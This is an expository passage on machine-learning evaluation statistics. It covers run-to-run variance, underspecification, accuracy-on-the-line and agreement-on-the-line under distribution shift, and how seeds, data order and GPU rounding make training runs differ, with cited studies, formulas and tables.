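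### Why two runs disagree about as often as each errs

Sometimes the amount of luck can be predicted from the error rate alone. This depends on a property called class-wise calibration. Suppose that engineers train many skin-lesion models and collect all the photographs that exactly 30 per cent of the models label as melanoma. If the pipeline is class-wise calibrated, 30 per cent of those photographs really show melanomas. In general, for every class c and every share q,

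P(y = c | a share q of runs predicts c) = q.

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) used this property to explain why the disagreement rate between two runs is often close to their error rate, although equal accuracy alone does not require this. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, the average error rate was 33.7 per cent and the average disagreement rate was 30.7 per cent.

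With two classes, the proof considers the inputs that a share q of runs labels positive. Two runs disagree when one labels an input positive and the other labels it negative, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of these inputs is truly positive, and a share 1 − q of runs is wrong on those. A share q of runs is wrong on the remaining share 1 − q of inputs. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

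Each of these inputs contributes a coin-flip variance of q(1 − q), exactly half its error rate. Averaged over all inputs and divided by n, this gives Jordan's formula for two classes:

variance between runs ≈ error rate / 2n.

The formula leaves out the distribution-wise variance, on the assumption that it is negligible. With a 5 per cent error rate and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is √(0.05 / 20,000), or 0.16 points. With a 10 per cent error rate and 300 test examples, a realistic size for a medical study, it is √(0.10 / 600), or 1.3 points. Two runs tested on those 300 examples could easily differ by two points without either being better.

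Jordan checked the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation between tasks. For more than two classes, he proved only a lower bound, which is the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. This bound is too low to be useful for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The calibration assumption may fail under a distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations of training and test style, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 larger networks on CIFAR-10 for *A Note on "Assessing Generalization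 of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022). They found that the networks' joint calibration was worse on shifted images and on images where the networks disagreed more. They also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly.

With two classes, an engineer can avoid assuming that the models are calibrated by replacing the error rate in the formula with the disagreement rate, because the coin-flip variance is always half the disagreement rate. Suppose two runs each get 20 per cent of 10,000 shifted inputs wrong but disagree on only 10 per cent. The standard deviation due to luck is then 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.32 under the original formula. Neither version includes real differences between runs, which a shift can enlarge.

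### A thousand ImageNet networks

To measure those real differences, Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and applied his estimator to five test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard held-out photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and in varied settings | 0.179 |
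| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

The same 1,000 networks were almost identical in quality on ordinary photographs but measurably different on sketches. With test-set luck removed in both cases, the standard deviation between networks was 7.6 times as large on sketches as on photographs. This is good evidence for underspecification, because it rules out the objection that the extra variation comes from a smaller or harder test set. The ObjectNet estimate also fits the permutation tests of D'Amour and colleagues, which found small but systematic differences on that dataset.

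Held-out accuracy explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in accuracy on any of the other sets. One reason is that differences in held-out accuracy are mostly luck. The held-out scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, compared with 0.034 for true accuracy, so only about 8 per cent of their variance reflects true accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the network with the best held-out score out of 50 would be expected to beat the average by about 0.27 points on the held-out photographs, but by only about 0.02 points in true accuracy.

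The differences on sketches are real but small. Two randomly chosen networks would differ by about 0.3 points on average, and even the best of 50 would be only about 0.6 points better than average. By comparison, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models on pixelated images, and 17 points for McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies on sentences with subject and object swapped. The size of the differences can therefore vary widely between shifts, and the most dramatic examples are a poor guide to what is typical.

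Jordan says the cause is unknown but mentions a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). In a simple logistic regression, they found that a model's behaviour depends more on its starting weights when the test inputs lie outside the range of the training data. That would explain why the networks differed on sketches but hardly differed on new photographs of the usual kind.

### Differences that accuracy does not capture

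Two models with the same true accuracy can still behave differently. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and compared each network's confidence with the average of the other 99. Two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with that average could have different patterns of confidence, with one unsure about more images than the other. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a specialist would refer more patients with one such model than with the other.

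Some differences between runs hold up much better in Jordan's split test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applied it to the ten networks whose certified robustness had varied widely between seeds. Their accuracy on handwritten digits had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, partly because training stopped once each network reached 99.4 per cent. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of almost 29 points, though it could have been at most 5 if the results on the 100 test images were independent. The networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.96, so the differences in certified robustness are almost entirely real.

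The evidence is weaker for ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. At five of six settings, the standard deviation of their certified robustness was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which chance variation from using only 100 images could largely explain. The correlation between halves was also much lower. The paper gives its minimum as 0.31 in one place and 0.46 in another.

Adding test data is another way to separate luck from real differences. Ginjala and colleagues measured how unequally their speech models treated accents, using the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among accent groups. When they increased the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for a single model became nine times narrower. The ratio's standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so the small test set did not cause this variation. However, the ratio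 closely followed the models' overall error rates, so most of its variation probably reflects some runs being worse at the whole task, with little separate effect on fairness.

### When training itself is unstable

Real differences can also be large without any distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, BERT-Base, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21 points. For BERT-Large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real.

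Earlier researchers had advised fine-tuning BERT-Large several times and keeping the best run. Jordan's results support that advice for BERT-Large but not for BERT-Base. The BERT-Base runs in the top 15 per cent on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. An engineer can find and discard bad BERT-Large runs using ordinary held-out data, which doesn't reveal failures from underspecification.

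Unstable training still occurs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that one method, trained with three different seeds, scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When one of these models answered the problems again, its score typically changed by only about 0.6 points. The choice of problems can't explain the 43.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores either, since the standard error of any score on 500 problems is at most 2.2 points.

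A standard deviation may be a poor summary of the differences between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models to operate a computer, and ten runs on the hardest task fell into two apparent clusters. About 40 per cent scored near 0.09 and the others near 0.80, so the average was not close to either group. Ten runs is a small sample, and a test for two clusters gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

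### Claims that one method is better

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that repeated runs on one fixed set of questions can't show how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 questions right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would produce the same two-point lead every time, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces this uncertainty, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong.

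*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* combines luck in the choice of test cases with luck in training in one calculation. It extends a method by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimate the probability that the model with the higher score is actually no better. For models that outline organs or tumours, the original method calculates the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

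SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B) / n,

where n is the number of test cases, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores across cases, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores. The extended version adds the seed variances δ_A² and δ_B². It assumes that seeds affect the two methods independently and that scores across seeds roughly follow a bell curve. It sets δ to 0.01 for both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, a middle value among the earlier results it collects.

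With the study's typical values, s = 0.197 and r = 0.67, the standard error for 100 cases rises from 0.016 to 0.021. The lead needed to keep the probability of a false claim below 5 per cent rises from about 0.027 to 0.035. More test cases shrink only the first part of the formula, so even an unlimited test set would require a lead of about 0.023. With such a test set, a lead of 0.01 would still have a 24 per cent chance of being false. The study's own simulations similarly show that researchers need a difference of more than three points to be confident. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in accuracy was not enough.

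These thresholds are probably too high for large test sets. The values of δ come from studies that tested models on 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's work shows that raw differences between seeds on such small sets contain a lot of test-set luck. The term that shrinks with n already includes that luck, and δ, which stays fixed as n grows, includes some of it again. The study acknowledges that it may overestimate false claims on large test sets. A better δ would include only the distribution-wise variance, which researchers could estimate by retraining each method many times.

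## Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Most of the experiments described so far compared models from a single pipeline, with nearly identical held-out scores. Models from different pipelines can differ by tens of percentage points, and across that wider range, held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy on shifted data very well. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out score against its score on shifted data, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line.

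This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is the best evidence that ordinary validation is more informative than the work on underspecification suggests. If the pattern held everywhere, an engineer choosing a model for a new hospital could pick the one with the best held-out score.

### Accuracy on the line

The relation is much closer to a straight line after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a line on the ordinary scale would eventually run off the end. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the probit reverses this calculation. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2, so a rise from 84 to 97.7 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 84 per cent. On this scale, the relation is

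Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated a slope a of 0.946 and an intercept b of −0.309 for ImageNet and its newer counterpart, ImageNet-V2. A model with 76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.706. The line gives 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359, which converts back to 64 per cent. For a model with 86 per cent accuracy, the result is 76 per cent. Both models lose accuracy on the new photographs, but the better model's lead grows from 10 to 12 percentage points.

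The table gives R² for some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new set made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
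| Computer-generated pictures of objects | The same objects with altered lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |

Changing the architecture, the settings or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Earlier attempts to make models more robust, such as training them on deliberately distorted images, had also failed to lift them above the line on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet or the satellite images. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter test of whether a new method itself makes a model more robust. The model must score higher on shifted data than the line predicts from its held-out accuracy.

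### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in one simple case. The two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each input x is a list of d numbers, scattered around the point μy with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The linear classifier predicts the sign of θ · x for some list of weights θ.

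Its accuracy on P depends on how many standard deviations separate the centre of each class from the decision boundary, which gives Φ⁻¹(acc_P) = θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖). Substituting the shifted values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (β/γσ) · (θ · Δ / ‖θ‖).

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term measures how far the shift points along the classifier's own direction, and it is the only reason why two classifiers with equal held-out accuracy could differ on Q. If Δ is independent of θ, this term is usually tiny, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the term is no larger than

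(β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

If β = γσ, δ = 0.05 and there are 10,000 dimensions, the classifier's accuracy on Q lies within about 1.1 points of the line. With 80 dimensions, as in D'Amour and colleagues' calculation, it could be up to 12 points away.

That calculation deliberately broke the theorem's condition by choosing a shift that targeted one model's weakness. An ordinary shift can also break it without anyone targeting a model. If a clinic stops marking suspicious lesions with ink, the shift removes a cue that many models learned to use in training. The direction of this shift depends on the same training data that determined θ, whereas a random Δ would have almost no component along that cue.

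The theorem also assumes that the scatter is the same in every direction, which isn't true of photographs. Miller and colleagues show that when the scatter varies by direction, adding equal noise in all directions can destroy the line. On CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44 with equal noise, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs. The theory is far too simple to describe real images, but it explains at least one exception to the line.

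### Tissue from an unseen hospital

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of small images of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and photographs its tissue differently. Models with about 95 per cent held-out accuracy had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent.

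These models differed in architecture as well as seed. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely when they averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the seed can't be the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between the two scores. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

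Some of the variation may be luck. Many of the images come from the same slides and look alike, so a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge others, and the test set is effectively smaller than it seems. In an experiment that imitated this problem with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies increased the variation far more than filling the training set with them. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point range. For equally good models with a true accuracy of about 75 per cent to vary that much, the test set would have to be equivalent to only a few dozen independent images.

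Miller and colleagues tested models on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. Held-out accuracy predicted accuracy in those locations better for networks pretrained on ImageNet (R² = 0.88) than for models trained from scratch (R² = 0.54). The two groups also followed different linear trends, so an engineer who compared a model from each group by held-out accuracy could choose the wrong one, even if every model fell exactly on its group's trend line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may have helped the networks handle unfamiliar camera angles.

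### Wide and narrow ranges

D'Amour and colleagues found that held-out accuracy predicted stress-test scores poorly, while Miller and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy under many shifts very well. Results differ even on the same dataset, ObjectNet. Other researchers had reported a linear trend between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy across different ImageNet models, but the correlation was only 0.22 among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50.

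The two findings are compatible, because the correlation depends on how much the models' held-out scores differ. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a one-point gain in held-out accuracy brings a one-point gain on shifted data, on average, and that individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If s is the standard deviation of the held-out scores, then

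R² = s² / (s² + 0.5²).

For a varied collection of models with s = 10 points, R² is 0.998. For copies that differ only in seed, with s = 0.1 points, it is 0.04, a correlation of about 0.2. The line and the scatter around it are the same in both cases. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

Under the same assumptions, a model that leads by one point on held-out data has a 92 per cent chance of being better on shifted data. A lead of 0.1 points gives only a 56 per cent chance. In practice, the chance would be lower, because Jordan's results suggest that a lead that small is mostly luck on the held-out set.

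R² can also stay high when the scatter is much larger than half a point. The table repeats the calculation with standard deviations from earlier experiments, which were 2.4 points for the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images and 17 points for the BERT copies on sentences with subject and object swapped.

| Scatter around the line (points) | R² when held-out scores vary by 10 points | Correlation when they vary by 0.1 points |
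|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Even with an R² of 0.95, which would look like strong support for accuracy on the line, models with the same held-out score could differ as much under shift as the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated images. Anyone who has to deliver a single model should therefore look at the scatter in percentage points as well as R². Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model trained in the ordinary way on the original data lies within one percentage point of the line. Even if this is correct, two models with the same held-out score could differ by up to two points under shift.

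Jordan's estimate for ImageNet-V2 showed that the seed matters little on shifts that mild. On Camelyon17, the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift is weak even across varied models, so restriction of range can't explain the weakness there.

### When higher held-out accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

Held-out accuracy is of little use for choosing between models if it correlates only weakly with accuracy under shift, and it favors the worse models if the correlation is negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations on Camelyon17. They started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000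 models.

The ten original networks had similar held-out accuracy but differed in accuracy at the new hospital. Among models built on the same network, changing the seed made little difference. The number of passes mattered more, and in nearly all cases models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do slightly worse at the new hospital. This pattern was hard to see because the held-out scores covered a narrow range. Teney and colleagues therefore trained further sets of 24 models, with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These models covered a wider range and showed the trade-off clearly. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

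Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes, and combined all ten original networks in one graph, the trade-off disappeared. The points formed a vertical streak, with similar held-out accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital. Researchers who keep only the models with the best held-out accuracy discard the ones that would reveal a trade-off.

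Teney and colleagues found some degree of inverse correlation on four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, adding one misleading feature can lower the error on P and raise it on Q. They call the underlying problem misspecification, which corresponds to a structural failure.

Teney and colleagues' survey of earlier papers is less convincing where it lists McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies among the inverse correlations, because those copies are an example of underspecification, not of a trade-off. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. The clearest trade-offs on Camelyon17 also came from models that they had deliberately made diverse, which engineers rarely do.

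Errors in the training labels can turn the correlation negative too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of a satellite image dataset in which the region of the world partly predicts the correct label. With correct labels, accuracy on held-out and shifted images rose together. The researchers then corrupted training labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted the corrupted training set perfectly, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the shifted images.

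To fit a wrongly labelled image, a network has to memorise details of that image that are irrelevant to the correct answer, such as the texture of a field. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features. They may reduce accuracy on held-out images only slightly, because their effects largely cancel out. A shift that changes many of these features at once can push the network's output consistently in the wrong direction.

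Their theorem describes this for a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features. Each has a weight between τ and M in size, and the shift moves them against the classifier's weights by an average of γ, with random variation σ. If C is the largest margin by which the classifier gets a positive example right, the probability that the shift overturns a correct positive prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

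Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

When τγ exceeds C/k, Γ increases with k, so a classifier that uses more nuisance features is easier to mislead. This result depends on the assumption that the shift works against the classifier's weights, whereas Miller and colleagues assume that the shift is independent of them. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exactly neutral shift is very unlikely, and that a slight misalignment is enough to mislead a classifier that uses many nuisance features.

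Corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is severe, and the effect also required the misleading link between region and label. When training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels, the correlation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Collecting more data of the same quality may not help. In a simulation with a linear classifier and noisy labels, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

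### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Accuracy on the line is less reassuring if it appears mainly because researchers tested mild shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue this about benchmarks for spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in use. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on such a cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the line, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a model resists spurious correlations.

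Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung in medical images. Many images of the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well in any hospital where most such images were taken after treatment, but it will fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. If all of a benchmark's hospitals take their images after treatment, models' accuracy under shift will probably still follow the linear trend with held-out accuracy, without revealing the fault.

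Accuracy on the line may still be a real pattern, because a benchmark that fails to test for spurious correlations may represent the shifts that many models meet, such as newer photographs of the same kinds of object. The article reports a recommendation that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That makes sense for testing resistance to misleading cues, but researchers can't use benchmarks chosen this way to estimate how common the pattern is in practice.

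The line can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the shifted test set.

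For example, suppose one model scores 10 points higher than another on held-out data, but 2 points lower on one half of the shifted data and 16 points higher on the other half. Its overall accuracy on the shifted data is then 7 points higher. If the first half consists of one clinic's patients, that clinic would be better off with the model with the lower held-out score.

A search through thousands of examples will find some on which better models do worse just by chance. The evidence is stronger because the examples in each subset share recognisable content, which examples picked by chance would not. However, the method needs labels for the shifted data, so an engineer can't use it to find the problem before collecting them.

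### Predicting accuracy without labels

Using the line to predict accuracy at a new site requires its slope and intercept, and estimating them directly takes labelled data from that site. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for neural networks. They measured the agreement rate of pairs of models, which is one minus the disagreement rate and requires no labels. Across hundreds of networks and more than 20 benchmarks, they observed three properties, which they call agreement-on-the-line:

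1. When the networks' accuracies on P and Q lie close to a line on the probit scale, so do the agreement rates of pairs of networks.
2. The two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the relation between the accuracies is weak, the relation between the agreement rates is weak as well.

To estimate a network's accuracy on Q, an engineer trains several networks and measures how often each pair agrees on held-out inputs and on unlabelled inputs from Q. The engineer then fits a line to the agreement rates and applies it to the network's held-out accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76 per cent held-out accuracy, this line gives an estimate of 66 per cent, and the accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 64 per cent.

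Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version, which needs at least three networks and makes direct use of how often each one agrees with the others on Q. For networks h and h′, it combines the two lines into

½[Φ⁻¹(acc_Q(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_Q(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(agr_Q) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(acc_P(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_P(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(agr_P)}.

Here agr_P and agr_Q are the pair's agreement rates. The engineer can measure everything on the right-hand side without labels from Q. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and solving the equations together gives an estimate for every network. The table compares this method's average error with that of assuming that accuracy equals agreement, the relation Jiang and colleagues studied.

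| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | Average error, line method (points) | Average error, accuracy = agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The estimates are worst on the wildlife and tissue images, where the agreement line fits badly. An engineer could therefore tell from unlabelled images that held-out accuracy is a poor guide at the new hospital, but could not tell which network to choose instead. Under a mild shift, the method is also not precise enough to rank copies of a network that differ only in seed, because its average errors of one or two points are much larger than the differences between the copies.

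No one has fully explained why the two lines match. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, they matched only for neural networks. Random forests and other traditional models followed the accuracy line, but the line for their agreement rates had a different slope or intercept.

The match can also fail when models share a misleading cue. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) tested this with spurious correlations, which bend the relation between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q into a crescent. The agreement rates also formed a crescent, but it lay above the one for accuracy. Models that rely on the same cue tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

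Pretrained models have a similar problem, because copies fine-tuned from the same weights often make the same kinds of mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of training examples, and a different random subset of them. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. For CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, estimates of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 15 per cent of the true accuracy with random starting weights and 37 per cent with a different data order.

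This failure is easy to miss because the agreement rates still lay close to a line when the copies of CLIP differed only in data order or training subset. But that line was too close to the diagonal, where agreement is the same on P and Q, so an engineer who relied on it would underestimate the loss of accuracy under the shift. Copies from several different pretrained models can also work. On language tasks, both lines appeared even when the models had learned from different collections of text. The study's models include GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, all several generations old by 2026.

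## What makes two training runs differ?

In the CLIP experiments, the results depended on whether the copies differed in starting weights or in the order of training examples. Changing an ordinary random seed changes both, along with other things. Some variation between runs doesn't come from the seed.

### Where chance enters

A network normally starts from random weights because if all the units in a layer started identical, they would receive identical corrections and never learn different features. A fine-tuned model starts from pretrained weights, but its new final layer usually starts from random ones.

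The algorithm then works through the training examples in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. A random shuffle decides which examples share a batch and which come first. Many pipelines also use dropout and data augmentation, which might randomly crop or flip each image. All these steps draw on a random number generator, so engineers can repeat them exactly by fixing its seed.

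Rounding errors are harder to control. In the common 32-bit format, a computer keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. Adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to 100,000,000, it rounds the result back to 100,000,000, and adding −100,000,000 then gives 0.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts that it calculates in parallel, and may combine the results in whatever order they finish. That order can change from run to run, and no seed controls it. The effect is normally far smaller than in the example. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one operation. A different software version or type of GPU can also change how the machine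 carries out a calculation, so a run that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another.

### A change of one bit

For each of these sources, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. To isolate rounding, they fixed every seed and left only cuDNN, a library of low-level GPU operations, in its usual non-deterministic mode. The table shows that no source alone produced much less variation than all of them together, so the sources do not each add their own share of the variation.

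| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate of two runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6 |

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight in the first layer and moved it to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two and 10.4 points after three. Both networks were about 90 per cent accurate by the end of training, but networks that start with this tiny difference disagree on about as many images as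 networks with different seeds.

The sources of variation look interchangeable because each changes the weights at least slightly, and training amplifies even the slightest change. In a small language model and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, changing one bit caused about as much disagreement between runs as varying every source. Two ResNet-18 runs disagreed on 20.6 per cent of photographs after a one-bit change and 20.7 per cent when every source varied. On handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as varying every source.

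A linear model did not amplify the change, and no prediction differed between runs. Its loss has no separate minima for training to end up in. Adding one fully connected hidden layer produced a disagreement rate of 23 per cent.

Summers and Dinneen tried to make training less sensitive. They trained for between 50 and 2,000 passes, changed the learning rate, varied the optimiser's momentum (how much of each update carries over to the next) and switched to the Adam optimiser. They also capped the size of the updates, averaged the weights over the course of training, and averaged each update over slightly shifted copies of the weights. None of these changes reduced the variation without lowering accuracy. Averaging several predictions for each image did help, but it left training as unstable as before.

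All these measurements used ordinary test data, on which most of the difference in accuracy between fully trained networks is due to chance. They don't show that one bit can determine whether a model learns a good rule or a misleading shortcut. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a stress test.

### Starting weights or data order?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, separated the effects of starting weights and data order on a network's predictions. Starting weights had the larger effect, although data order mattered more at higher learning rates.

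Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, came to a similar conclusion with a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. Two runs on a CPU gave different predictions for 8.0 per cent of images when both the starting weights and the data order varied. Using the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7 per cent, while using the same data order left it almost unchanged at 7.9 per cent. With both fixed, the disagreement fell to zero on the CPU but only to 3.7 per cent on a GPU, where rounding still varied.

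In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks and varied each source of randomness 200 times. They write that starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variance of the score, although Jordan cites them as finding that data order had a larger effect. Both contributed less than the random choice of examples for training and testing. In a separate experiment, they repeated the automated search for good settings, such as the learning rate, and found that chance in this search caused about as much variance as the starting weights. Someone who fixes the training seed but repeats the search can therefore still get a noticeably different model.

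These studies differ in what they measured. Fort and colleagues and Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared predictions on individual images, while Bouthillier and colleagues compared overall scores. Two runs can score the same while disagreeing on many images. The choice of measure can't fully explain the conflicting results, though, because Summers and Dinneen also measured disagreement on CIFAR-10 and found no difference between the sources.

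Jordan found that the effect of each source of randomness depends on how long training lasts. He varied the starting weights, data order and augmentation, separately and together. When networks trained for one pass through the data, accuracy varied 25 to 40 per cent less with one source varying than with all three. After 64 passes, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points with only the starting weights varying and 0.160 with all three, a difference indistinguishable from zero in 4,000 runs.

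He also repeated the one-bit experiment with a change that was thousands of times larger but still small, multiplying one weight by 1.001. In short training runs, the changed and original networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of images, compared with about 8.5 per cent for networks with different seeds. After 128 passes, the rates were nearly equal, at 5.14 and 5.19 per cent respectively. A small change apparently needs time to grow to its full effect, so short training may explain some of the earlier results in which one source stood out. It is less clear whether short training explains why GPU rounding alone had about half the full effect for Bhojanapalli and colleagues but nearly all of it for Summers and Dinneen.

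### Repeatable training and its cost

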